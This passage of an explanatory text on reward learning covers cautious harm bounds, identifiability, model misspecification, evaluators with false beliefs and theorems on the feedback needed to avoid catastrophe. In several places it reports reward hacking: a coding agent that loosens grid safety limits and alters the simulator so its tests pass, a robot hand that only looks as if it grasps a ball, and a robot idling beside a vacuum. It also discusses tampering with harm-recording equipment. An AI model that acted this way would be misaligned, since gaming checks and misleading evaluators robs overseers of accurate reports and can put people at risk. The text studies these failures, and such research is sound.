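Flexible priors leave many theories plausible, and some predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues ask how a system can put an upper bound on the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the right one. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the right member's.

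To be useful, the committee has to exclude far-fetched theories without excluding the truth. The method does this in three steps:

1. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. Evidence can mislead, but the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × p is at most δ, for any δ between 0 and 1.
2. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Admit each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so if α is below δ × p, the true theory is always admitted unless the unlucky event in step 1 occurs.
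3. Take the highest probability of harm that any admitted theory gives to an action. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this is an upper limit on the true probability of harm, at every moment and for every action.

Suppose that reaching across the shelf has a 30% chance of breaking the figure, and that this counts as harm only if the owner cares about it. The robot assigns a 5% probability to the theory that she cares and 95% to the theory that she doesn't, so the average chance of harm is 1.5%. If δ is 0.1 and the true theory is that she cares, p is 0.05, so α must be below 0.005. The theory that she cares then qualifies, and the upper limit on the chance of harm is 30%. A robot that refuses any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would reach across if it used the average, but goes round because it uses the upper limit.

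Bengio and colleagues also give a limit that is easier to calculate. It is the largest product of any theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ × p. In this example it comes to 3, which is useless as a limit on a probability. They prove a tighter result for independent observations from a fixed distribution, which needs only the theory with the largest product. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

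The guarantee requires the true theory to be in the hypothesis space, and the designer has to choose α without knowing p. Under a simplicity prior, α may have to be extremely small. If the true theory takes 50 bits to write, α must be below about 10⁻¹⁶ for δ = 0.1. The committee would then contain extremely improbable theories, including many under which harmless actions count as dangerous.

One advantage of a small α is that it can help the system avoid tampering with the equipment that records harm, even before it has seen a case of tampering. Suppose the harm signal marks real harm under one theory and only *recorded* harm under another. Both theories predict the same data as long as the equipment works, so evidence can't separate them. With a small enough α, the committee includes both, and the system can avoid tampering if the first theory treats it as harmful.

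The researchers tested the idea on a simulated game with ten possible actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. Higher rewards were better for the agent, but a reward above a threshold made the game explode. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of explosion was too high. Across 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, the guardrail blocked almost everything when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked almost nothing and the game often exploded. At values in between, the cautious rule performed much like averaging over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

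These results don't show that the rule improves on ordinary averaging at a useful level of caution. Risk also accumulates over a game. If every move carried a 10% chance of an explosion, a guardrail set at 10% would allow all of them, and a 25-move game would have a 93% chance of an explosion. Bengio and colleagues write that a practical version would need a source of information about what counts as harm, a way to find the most cautious theory quickly, and protection against errors in the estimated posterior, which an agent might learn to exploit.

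### Language models as priors over preferences

A good prior for the living room would make the robot more careful with porcelain heirlooms than with newspapers. Earlier, the designer had to set a prior for each kind of object by hand to achieve this. A language model has learned about what people value from a lot of text, so it could supply different priors for different objects without any comparisons from the owner.

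*Agentic-Priors* (2026) tests language models in this role. The model supplies a Gaussian prior over a user's preferences, and an ordinary Bayesian learner updates it with the user's choices. The paper compares this prior with three others in the same learner: an uninformed one, one fitted to other users' choices, and one from AutoElicit, an earlier method for obtaining priors from language models. Some versions also use facts about the user. The paper also tests whether an explicit prior and choice model are needed by having the language model predict choices directly from the user's information and past answers. Even if direct prediction were as accurate, it would not by itself give a pessimistic planner the posterior it needs.

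In robotics, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) treats a reward function written by a language model as one possible starting point for learning from preferences, alongside rewards written by people or learned from demonstrations. The designer describes the environment and the goal to the language model. As in the driving system, the person's comparisons then only have to correct the starting point.

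*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to search for reward functions written as computer code. An evolutionary search repeatedly revises the code using examples of expert behaviour and negative examples. In tests with several tasks, it reliably took fewer than 100 rounds to find a reward function that scored well, and it needed no new behaviour from the agent being trained. Such code is easier to inspect than a neural network, and the language model's learned bias towards plausible reward code partly replaces a simplicity prior. But some reward functions that fit the examples failed to teach the right behaviour because they gave too little guidance along the way, so the researchers had the language model add intermediate rewards.

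The person can also help set the prior. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options and then see short statements of what the system would infer from their choice. They can affirm or edit these statements, and their responses set the centre of a Gaussian prior. The system then fits the reward model using that prior, the choices and an ordinary squared penalty.

This could reveal errors that comparisons alone would not reveal. In an earlier example, a prior that linked speed with carelessness about ornaments led the robot to infer that disturbing the heirloom was slightly good. If the robot had put that inference into words, the owner could have struck it out. But the statements cover only the dimensions of preference that the method has found, and one version ignores everything else. If fragility is not among those dimensions, the owner never sees a statement about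 it.

A language model's prior can also be too confident. Suppose the prior sets the mean for moving an old porcelain figure at −3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but this owner bought hers at a petrol station and doesn't care about it. By the same calculation as for the newspapers, she would have to answer about 67 questions, all in favour of moving it, to raise the estimate to zero.

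## What happens when the assumptions about people are wrong?

A richer set of possible reward functions doesn't help the household robot if it is wrong about how its owner's answers relate to what she wants. Every estimate so far has relied on an assumption about that relationship, usually the standard model of choice. Even if the assumption is right, several reward functions may explain her feedback equally well, however much of it she gives. This is called *ambiguity*, or partial identifiability. The posterior stays spread over those reward functions, so a pessimistic rule can take their disagreement into account. If the assumption is false, the robot's model is misspecified, and its posterior can narrow onto a wrong reward function, which removes any caution based on the spread.

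### What unlimited feedback leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which changes to a reward function each kind of feedback can never reveal, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

One such change is *potential shaping*. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

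to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gains 9 points for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for each further step it spends there and loses 10 for leaving. After discounting, these always add up to zero for a robot that starts outside the kitchen, so they never affect what it should do.

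Another is *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose reaching across the shelf leaves the heirloom intact 90% of the time and breaks it 10% of the time. One reward function gives 1 point if the heirloom survives and −10 if it breaks. Another gives −2 if it survives and 17 if it breaks. Reaching across has an average reward of −0.1 under both, so a person who acts on either will behave the same way, even though the second rewards breakage.

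| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping, and the rewards of events that no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; in some environments, everything but the order of rewards and which are zero |
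| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, redistribution and unreachable events |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Almost any change that keeps the expert's actions optimal |

In the top row, unlike in the earlier case, comparisons can fix the zero point of the rewards because the person also compares fragments of different lengths, including an empty one that is worth zero by definition. The result also treats b as known, which fixes the scale.

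Noisy comparisons provide more information than error-free ones because the error rate shows how large the reward gap is. An owner who never makes mistakes always picks the faster recording, whether it is better by 0.1 points or by 10. An owner who follows the standard model with b = 1 picks it about 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and almost always when the gap is 10. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

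Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy for the environment in which it learned. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only how outcomes rank. When outcomes are uncertain, the best policy also depends on the size of each gain and loss.

The ambiguity matters more if the robot moves to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if feedback can't distinguish reward functions that differ by redistribution, the learned reward for an action could be anything wherever that action's outcome probabilities change. Suppose the shelf in the redistribution example is shakier, so that reaching across breaks the heirloom half the time. The reach is then worth −4.5 under one reward function and 7.5 under the other. If the robot gives the two functions equal weight, its estimate has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 6. A robot that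 maximises expected reward reaches across, while one that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean gets −10.5 and goes round.

Combining kinds of feedback can reduce ambiguity if each reveals something the other doesn't. For example, asking the person to compare a recording in which the heirloom breaks with one in which it survives would distinguish the two reward functions. Watching the same person in several environments can also help.

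### Values or mistakes?

Watching people in more environments can't settle whether they do something because they want to or by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process, biases included, that turns wants into actions. They assume the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour.

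Suppose the owner always walks round the heirloom's shelf. Three explanations fit everything she does:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a robot serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes the best action | 1 point for each thing she does | Go round |
| She always takes the worst action | −1 point for each thing she does | Reach across |
| She follows fixed habits, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |

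None of the three is a sensible account of a person. Even under the top one, the robot assumes that a person wants the result of every mistake she makes. If she keeps knocking over a lamp, the robot infers that she wants the lamp on the floor.

The usual way to dismiss contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones, for example with a prior that gives shorter programs more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here:

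1. Take any planner and reward function that together produce the owner's behaviour. A short extra program can run the planner on the reward function and output the behaviour itself.
2. Another short program can turn that behaviour into any row of the table. For the bottom row, it only has to say "do this, whatever the reward".
3. Each row is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

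A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart that reverses both the planner and the reward function. If describing the reversal takes five extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the original by 32 to 1. Watching the person for longer can't change those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the ones in the table. It has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and even one person's judgement varies between occasions, so an explanation also has to specify whose judgement to use. A simplicity prior penalises these details, as it did the exception for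 the heirloom.

A designer could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. Adding running time to the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either, because the habit explanation is also quick to compute.

One reply is that designers can rule out absurd explanations with modest assumptions. For example, the standard model with b above zero excludes a person who always takes the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

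This is a good reply to the claim that inferring values is hopeless, but the robot then relies on an assumption that we can't fully check by observing behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is betting very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he is so confident. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. The paper suggests that how she reached her decision might reveal which explanation is right, but someone would first have to work out what the symbols in her brain mean.

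### How a posterior becomes confident and wrong

Suppose the robot assumes that fast tidying is either 2 points better than slow tidying or 2 points worse. It is actually 0.5 points better, so with b = 1 the owner picks the faster recording about 62% of the time. Fast tidying also scuffs the floor, which the robot correctly counts as a loss of 1 point. Tidying fast is therefore 0.5 points worse overall, and the robot should tidy slowly.

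As before, each fast pick multiplies the odds of "2 points better" by about 7.4, and each slow pick divides them by the same amount. The last column shows the robot's score for tidying fast, after subtracting the scuffing and two standard deviations.

| Fast picks, slow picks | Chance of "2 points better" | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.00 | −5.0 |
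| 2, 1 | 88% | 1.52 | 1.30 | −2.1 |
| 12, 8 | 99.97% | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| 62, 38 | Almost 100% | 2.00 | Almost 0 | 1.0 |

After three answers, the robot is uncertain and rightly tidies slowly. After 20, it is nearly certain of a false reward and tidies fast, even though it still applies the same pessimistic rule. A robot this confident would also have little reason to ask its owner.

In general, the posterior settles on the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour. Here that is "2 points better", with a divergence of 0.22 nats per answer, compared with 0.71 for "2 points worse". But KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts her answers, and the best predictor may still lead to harmful actions.

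### How much error can a model tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model of a person are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

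A false assumption can be harmless if the person behaves as the model would predict for a reward equivalent to their true one. A wrong value of b meets this condition because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

This standard treats a tiny error and a total reversal as equally bad. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace it with a distance that ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

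Suppose, for example, that the owner slightly prefers routine A and would pick it 50.5% of the time. But routine B always appears on the left of the screen, and she has a slight tendency to click on the left, so she picks A only 49.5% of the time. The robot infers that B is better. A change of one percentage point in her behaviour has made the inferred reward the opposite of the true one, at a distance of 1. If b is 1, choosing B loses only 0.02 points. If she answers very unreliably, with b = 0.01, the same percentages imply a loss of 2 points.

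A robot that assumes the wrong discount rate can also infer the reverse of a person's preference. Suppose a quick tidy is worth 1 point today and a thorough one is worth 1.5 points next week, but the owner values a reward half as much if she has to wait a week. She picks the quick tidy, because 1 is more than 0.75. A robot that assumes she doesn't mind waiting infers that she likes the quick result more than the thorough one.

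These guarantees have to hold for every reward function under consideration, so a model that fails the test has at least one bad case, though such cases may be rare in practice.

### Wrong options

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. A cheaper bag with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

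The researchers simulated this kind of error in four small grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration they could, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of options. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
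|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The top two rows show opposite errors. If the person would give the same demonstration in both cases, swapping the real and assumed options reverses the sign of the regret, so random errors of these two kinds cancel out on average. Assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident, while assuming too many tended to make it underconfident.

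In the bottom row, the person's demonstration can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the person could only choose between bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava. This inference is the opposite of the truth, and a careful rule for acting on the posterior doesn't correct it. The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

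Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The fourth row shows that this isn't a complete defence. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person could stop anywhere. This small mismatch produced a regret of 0.67. The experiments used simple grids and mostly random sets of options, so they can't show how often real people's blind spots cause each kind of error.

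### A wrong rationality coefficient

A wrong b is harmless for ranking policies only when data is unlimited. It matters a great deal when there are only a few answers and a limited set of possible rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating b does more damage than underestimating it.

If the person chooses an option worse than the best one by some gap, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−b × gap). Suppose the owner accidentally picks a recording 2 points worse than the best. At b = 1, this limit is about 14%. At b = 5, it is about 0.005%, so a single slip can almost eliminate the true reward function. If she never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any b, and setting b too low only leaves the robot less certain than it could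 be.

The researchers propose estimating b instead of fixing it at 1. They tell a person what reward to pursue, watch how well the person pursues it, and find the b that best explains the result. When simulated people followed the standard model, an estimate from four practice rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, worked almost as well as knowing the true b.

They also simulated people with biases that the standard model doesn't include. Estimating b helped with short-sighted people and with people who paid attention only to the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic, because no value of b described them well. Even where estimating b helped, it often did much worse than using a correct model of the bias.

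A study with seven people had similar results. Each person gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, and estimating b for these demonstrations improved the inferred rewards. Estimating b made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This supports using a separate b for each kind of feedback, though the group was very small. The method also relies on calibration tasks with a known reward, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how best to estimate b without such tasks.

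### Evaluators with false beliefs

People can also misjudge what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because in the video it looked as if it was holding the ball.

They propose attributing the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. A list of features describes the recording, e is the strength of each feature as the evaluator perceives it, and w is how much the evaluator values each feature. The feedback is then w·e, even if the real features of the behaviour are different.

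Suppose the owner gives 1 point for fast tidying and −10 for disturbing the heirloom. In one recording, the robot tidies fast and disturbs the heirloom, but a chair hides this from the camera. She gives the recording 1 point. If the robot already knows that speed is worth 1 point and assumes she saw everything, it will infer that disturbing the heirloom is harmless. If it knows she believed the heirloom was undisturbed, it can't learn from her rating whether she minds it being disturbed.

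In another recording, the arm passes safely behind the shelf but appears to hit the heirloom. She rates this recording −9. A robot with an accurate model of what she believed can now infer that disturbing the heirloom is worth −10, although nothing touched it in that recording.

Lang and Forré show that if the model of the evaluator's beliefs is correct and the evaluator's perceptions cover all the combinations of features that can occur, the feedback determines the value of every behaviour. If the perceptions don't cover them all, some ambiguity remains. With only the hidden collision, for example, the heirloom's weight would stay at its prior.

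Nobody can list a real person's features and beliefs exactly. The researchers therefore require only a model flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true belief model allows. A more flexible model can meet this requirement more easily, but it can also leave more ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large pretrained AI models. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. The difficult part is finding out what an evaluator believed when the AI system understands the situation better than the evaluator does.

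### Using poor fit as a warning

In the example with two hypotheses, the problem is visible in the 100 answers but not in the posterior. If fast tidying were 2 points better, the owner would have picked it about 88 times. She picked it 62 times, about eight standard deviations too few. A designer can look for such a mismatch by checking how well the best hypothesis predicts the feedback.

Andreea Bobu and colleagues built a robot version of this check in 2020, in *Quantifying hypothesis space misspecification in learning from human–robot demonstrations and physical corrections*. Their robot estimates b along with the reward. If no reward function it can represent explains a person's push, the estimated b is low and the robot learns little from that push. This helps when the robot's reward functions lack an important feature, because the robot doesn't attribute the correction to the features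 it has.

In the tidying example, the best-fitting b for a gap of 2 points is about 0.24 instead of 1. But an owner with that b and a gap of 2 answers the same way as one with b = 1 and a gap of 0.5. A low b may therefore mean that she is careless or that the robot has left out the right hypothesis. Her answers about the rest of the room can help show which. If she answers reliably about most of it and seems random only near one shelf, she probably cares about something there that the robot can't represent.

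Even with b lowered to 0.24, the robot still tidies fast, because the 100 answers favour "2 points better" by more than 100,000 to 1. It also has to treat the low b as a warning and return to a default. Freedman and colleagues likewise suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe baseline when a person chooses something the robot thought impossible.

These checks miss mistakes that a wrong reward explains well. A reward for flashy packaging fits the peanut purchase, and a reward for putting the hand in front of the ball fits the evaluators' praise. The checks also need enough data. Two fast picks and one slow one are too few to reveal a mistake, because even with a true gap of 2 points, at least one pick in three would be slow about 32% of the time.

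### Discounting the data

A designer who doubts the model can make the robot learn more slowly. A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r)^η × P(r)

With η = 0.05, 100 answers count as much as five. For a MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior, tempering is the same as multiplying the prior's variance by η, so the estimate stays closer to the prior's centre. This makes that default more important, and tempering protects the heirloom only if the default is safe.

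The main argument for tempering comes from Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). They studied regression problems in which the noise varied between data points but the model assumed it was constant. The ordinary posterior favoured needlessly complicated models that predicted badly, even though a good simple one was available. A smaller η corrected this. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data by testing how well each tempered posterior predicts the next observation.

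The household robot has a different problem, because both of its hypotheses are wrong. With η = 0.05, the 62 fast picks and 38 slow ones give "2 points better" a probability of about 92%. The standard deviation is 1.1 and the cautious score is about −1.5, so the robot tidies slowly, as it should. But after 1,000 answers in the same proportions, it is again almost certain of the wrong reward and tidies fast. Tempering at a fixed rate delays false confidence. The owner can use that time to correct the robot only if somebody adds hypotheses before the answers accumulate.

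## How much feedback would make the default unnecessary?

The household robot needs a default because its owner's feedback never fully specifies what she wants. With enough feedback, the designer might hope to drop the default and let the robot maximise the learned reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit on how much feedback that would take. Their theory covers *consequentialist* rewards, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. Such a reward lets a designer ask for a cancer cure without knowing how to find one. The theory does not cover rewards for copying a person's actions.

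### Two uninformed baselines

An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the highest expected true reward that such a policy can earn. For example, if the robot runs on a neural network with random settings, it will probably fall over and lie on the carpet, which is useless but leaves the heirloom untouched.

Suppose the robot knows its environment perfectly but maximises an *uninformed reward function*, such as a random network that scores camera images. A very capable robot would rearrange the house to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result would look nothing like a home. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the highest expected true reward from optimising an uninformed reward function. The two values have very similar roles to the baseline and orthogonal values described earlier.

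Performance below the *safety threshold*, V†, counts as catastrophic. V† is at most V₀ and at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the system optimises the best uninformed reward function.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

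### The first theorem

An outcome here is a complete course of events, such as everything that happens in the house over a year. Its *attainability* is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. The designer sets the reward before the agent learns about the environment, so the theorem averages attainability over the possible environments. If p is the highest average for any outcome, a proxy reward that keeps performance at or above the threshold must satisfy

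bits about the true reward ≥ KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

where KL(u ‖ v) = u log₂(u/v) + (1 − u) log₂((1 − u)/(1 − v)). This is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities u and v.

With a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level (V̄ + σ̄/2) of 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.33 bits. If the highest attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the owner would have to give at least 2.3 million answers. At one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, that would take her more than two years.

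| Threshold | Uninformed level | Highest attainability | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Attainability matters most. Making the uninformed level a hundred times worse only multiplies the requirement by about 2.4.

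The owner needs to give more answers if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she picks the better option 84% of the time, as in the calculation for the summarisation project, each answer carries at most 0.37 bits and she needs about 6.4 million of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as a channel in which people compress their values into judgements and then express those judgements as answers. It derives a minimum error that depends on the channel's capacity and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

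Developers can already collect millions of answers, and one of the networks in the reward-model tests described earlier learned from about 26 million comparisons. The theorem therefore rules out a safe proxy in practice only if attainability is far below one in a million. Marklund and colleagues think it is that low. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

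### Why the bits add up

The proof is easiest to follow in the toy case. Each outcome is safe with probability 1%, independently of the others, and attainable with probability one in a million. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million piles, then drawing one pile at random and making only its outcomes attainable.

1. The agent sees which pile is attainable and picks the outcome there with the highest proxy reward.
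2. The designer wrote the proxy before the draw, so its top choice has to be safe in about half of all the piles to reach a threshold of 0.5.
3. A choice made without information is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits about the rewards in that pile.
4. Rewards in different piles are independent, so information about one pile doesn't help with another. The designer has to supply 2.33 bits a million times.

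The designer can't save bits by concentrating on some of the piles. Guaranteeing a safe choice in just under half of them and ignoring the rest would also reach 0.5, but would take about 3.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy to a contingency plan. The plan has to name more than one safe outcome, because any single one will probably be unattainable. If each outcome is attainable with probability p, an agent working down the list would expect to try about 1/p of them before finding one it could reach.

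Even a proxy with enough bits may be unsafe, because the theorem gives only a minimum. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage one small error can do. In a household version of its example, the robot loses 1 point for each minute the vacuum cleaner is out and earns 20 points for finishing the cleaning, which is next due about 100 minutes later. Suppose the proxy is right except that it gives 1 point a minute for having the vacuum cleaner out, because people like to see the robot getting ready. The robot then stands beside the vacuum cleaner forever, because this earns a proxy reward of 1 a minute instead of about 0.2 from cleaning. Its true reward is −1 a minute.

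Van Roy describes a real case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred recordings in which the player made progress toward the key, and a policy trained on a reward learned from these preferences stopped at the top of the ladder.

It also matters which outcomes the feedback covers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to repair a proxy before optimising it. Its method chooses what to label by minimising the worst-case loss over an explicit class of possible rewards, whereas earlier methods chose cases where the model was uncertain.

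### How many unrelated kinds of outcome are there?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same prior distribution. Under this assumption, a robot that learns a broken heirloom is bad on Monday learns nothing about whether it is bad on Tuesday. Real preferences are not independent in this way. Van Roy gives the example of chess, where one sentence can state the whole reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player who knows this rule can score every position, even though chess has an enormous number of them.

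The second theorem allows some generalisation by dividing outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest average chance of reaching a group.

Whether grouping helps depends on which outcomes are attainable together. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given group about 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to under four. But Marklund and colleagues expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case where either all or none of the outcomes in a group are attainable, and each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, grouping makes no difference.

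That reply has a limit, because every policy leads to an outcome in one of the groups, so with N groups at least one must have an attainability of 1/N or more. If people care about only 1,000 unrelated kinds of outcome, the theorem can never require more than about 2,300 bits at these settings. The disagreement is therefore about how many kinds of outcome have to be valued separately. Human values probably involve more kinds than chess does, but neither theorem gives a number.

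Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a related problem for language models. A learner sees several responses to each prompt, labelled good or bad, and must later pick a good response to a new prompt. They define the *alignment dimension* of a set of reward functions as the largest number of response pairs for which every way of labelling one response in each pair good and the other bad fits some function in the set. A finite amount of feedback is enough exactly when this dimension is finite.

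If rewards are independent across infinitely many outcomes, the dimension is infinite. If a response is good whenever a weighted sum of ten known features passes a cut-off, the dimension is at most ten. It can be zero when there is a safe default. In one of their examples, the same response to each prompt is acceptable under every possible reward function, so a system that returns that response whenever it is available needs no feedback.

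They also find a case where finite feedback is enough but pessimism fails. Of two candidate responses, only the first is acceptable under some of the reward functions that fit the data, and only the second is acceptable under others. A pessimistic rule, which accepts a response only if it is acceptable under all of these functions, rejects both. Their own method learns to predict the winner of each pair and picks the response with the most wins.

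### What a prior or a pretrained model brings

The first theorem gives every outcome the same prior distribution, so it assumes that nobody has any idea which outcomes are better before the designer gives feedback. A prior drawn from a language model violates this assumption because it treats heirlooms and newspapers differently in any room and on any day.

The proxy may need millions of bits, but the theorem doesn't require them to come from new feedback. As plain text, 2.3 million bits is about 50,000 words, and a pretrained model is trained on far more than that. Most text contains little information about values, but some of the information the coding agent needs isn't about values. For example, if outcomes are raw computer logs, almost all possible logs are meaningless noise, which a model trained on real logs can already rule out. Pretraining is less likely to help with strange outcomes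 that a very capable agent could produce and nobody has written about.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers how many messages a person and an AI system must exchange before their estimates of some quantity agree. According to a result he credits to Scott Aaronson, if they start with the same prior, agreeing within 0.1 at least 90% of the time takes on the order of 1,000 messages, however many states the world has. Without a shared prior, Nayebi's upper bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so a billion states could mean on the order of a billion messages. He doubts that an AI system will share a prior with everyone it works with, since even two people seldom do. Agreement is also a different standard from a safe reward, so these figures can't replace those in the theorem.

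A pretrained model can also help by limiting what the system considers. Hanneke and colleagues assume that a reference policy gives a good response with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, 37 samples are enough to include a good response at least 97.5% of the time. The system only has to choose among those samples, whereas the agent in the first theorem searches everything it could bring about. Their guarantee concerns the average error rate, so the remaining errors could still be disastrous.

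### Perfect knowledge and a fixed reward

The first theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment exactly and finds the best possible policy for its proxy. A weaker agent might never find the loopholes. Marklund and colleagues add that current systems often stop learning before deployment and may not be optimising an explicit reward once deployed. They leave open when such systems are safe, so the theorem is mainly a warning about future systems.

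The designer has to cover a million piles because the reward is fixed in advance. In the toy case, if the designer could answer questions after the agent learned which pile was attainable, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. Van Roy therefore suggests continuing to learn the reward during use, as do Marklund and colleagues. This only works if the system asks before it does damage and the person can judge the answer, which the next section discusses.

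### Goldilocks' law

The third theorem keeps the reward fixed but limits how hard the agent can optimise it. Marklund and colleagues use the KL-penalised objective described earlier, with a reference policy P₀ that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. Assuming finite numbers of policies and outcomes, they prove that for any positive budget of bits, some proxy within that budget and some KL coefficient β give a higher expected true reward than V₀. They call this *Goldilocks' law*, because some optimisation improves on the default but too much leads to catastrophe.

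The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies, which all looked equally good beforehand, have some chance of differing in true value in the actual environment. If there is only one such policy, P₀ always chooses it. Any other policy then has infinite divergence from P₀, so the agent can't improve at any β.

To prove the result, they build a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent Gaussian noise. Making η smaller reduces the information to any level they like. They then start from an infinite penalty, where the agent follows P₀ and earns V₀, and relax it slightly. With 1/β as the measure of optimisation pressure, the true reward at first rises at a rate of

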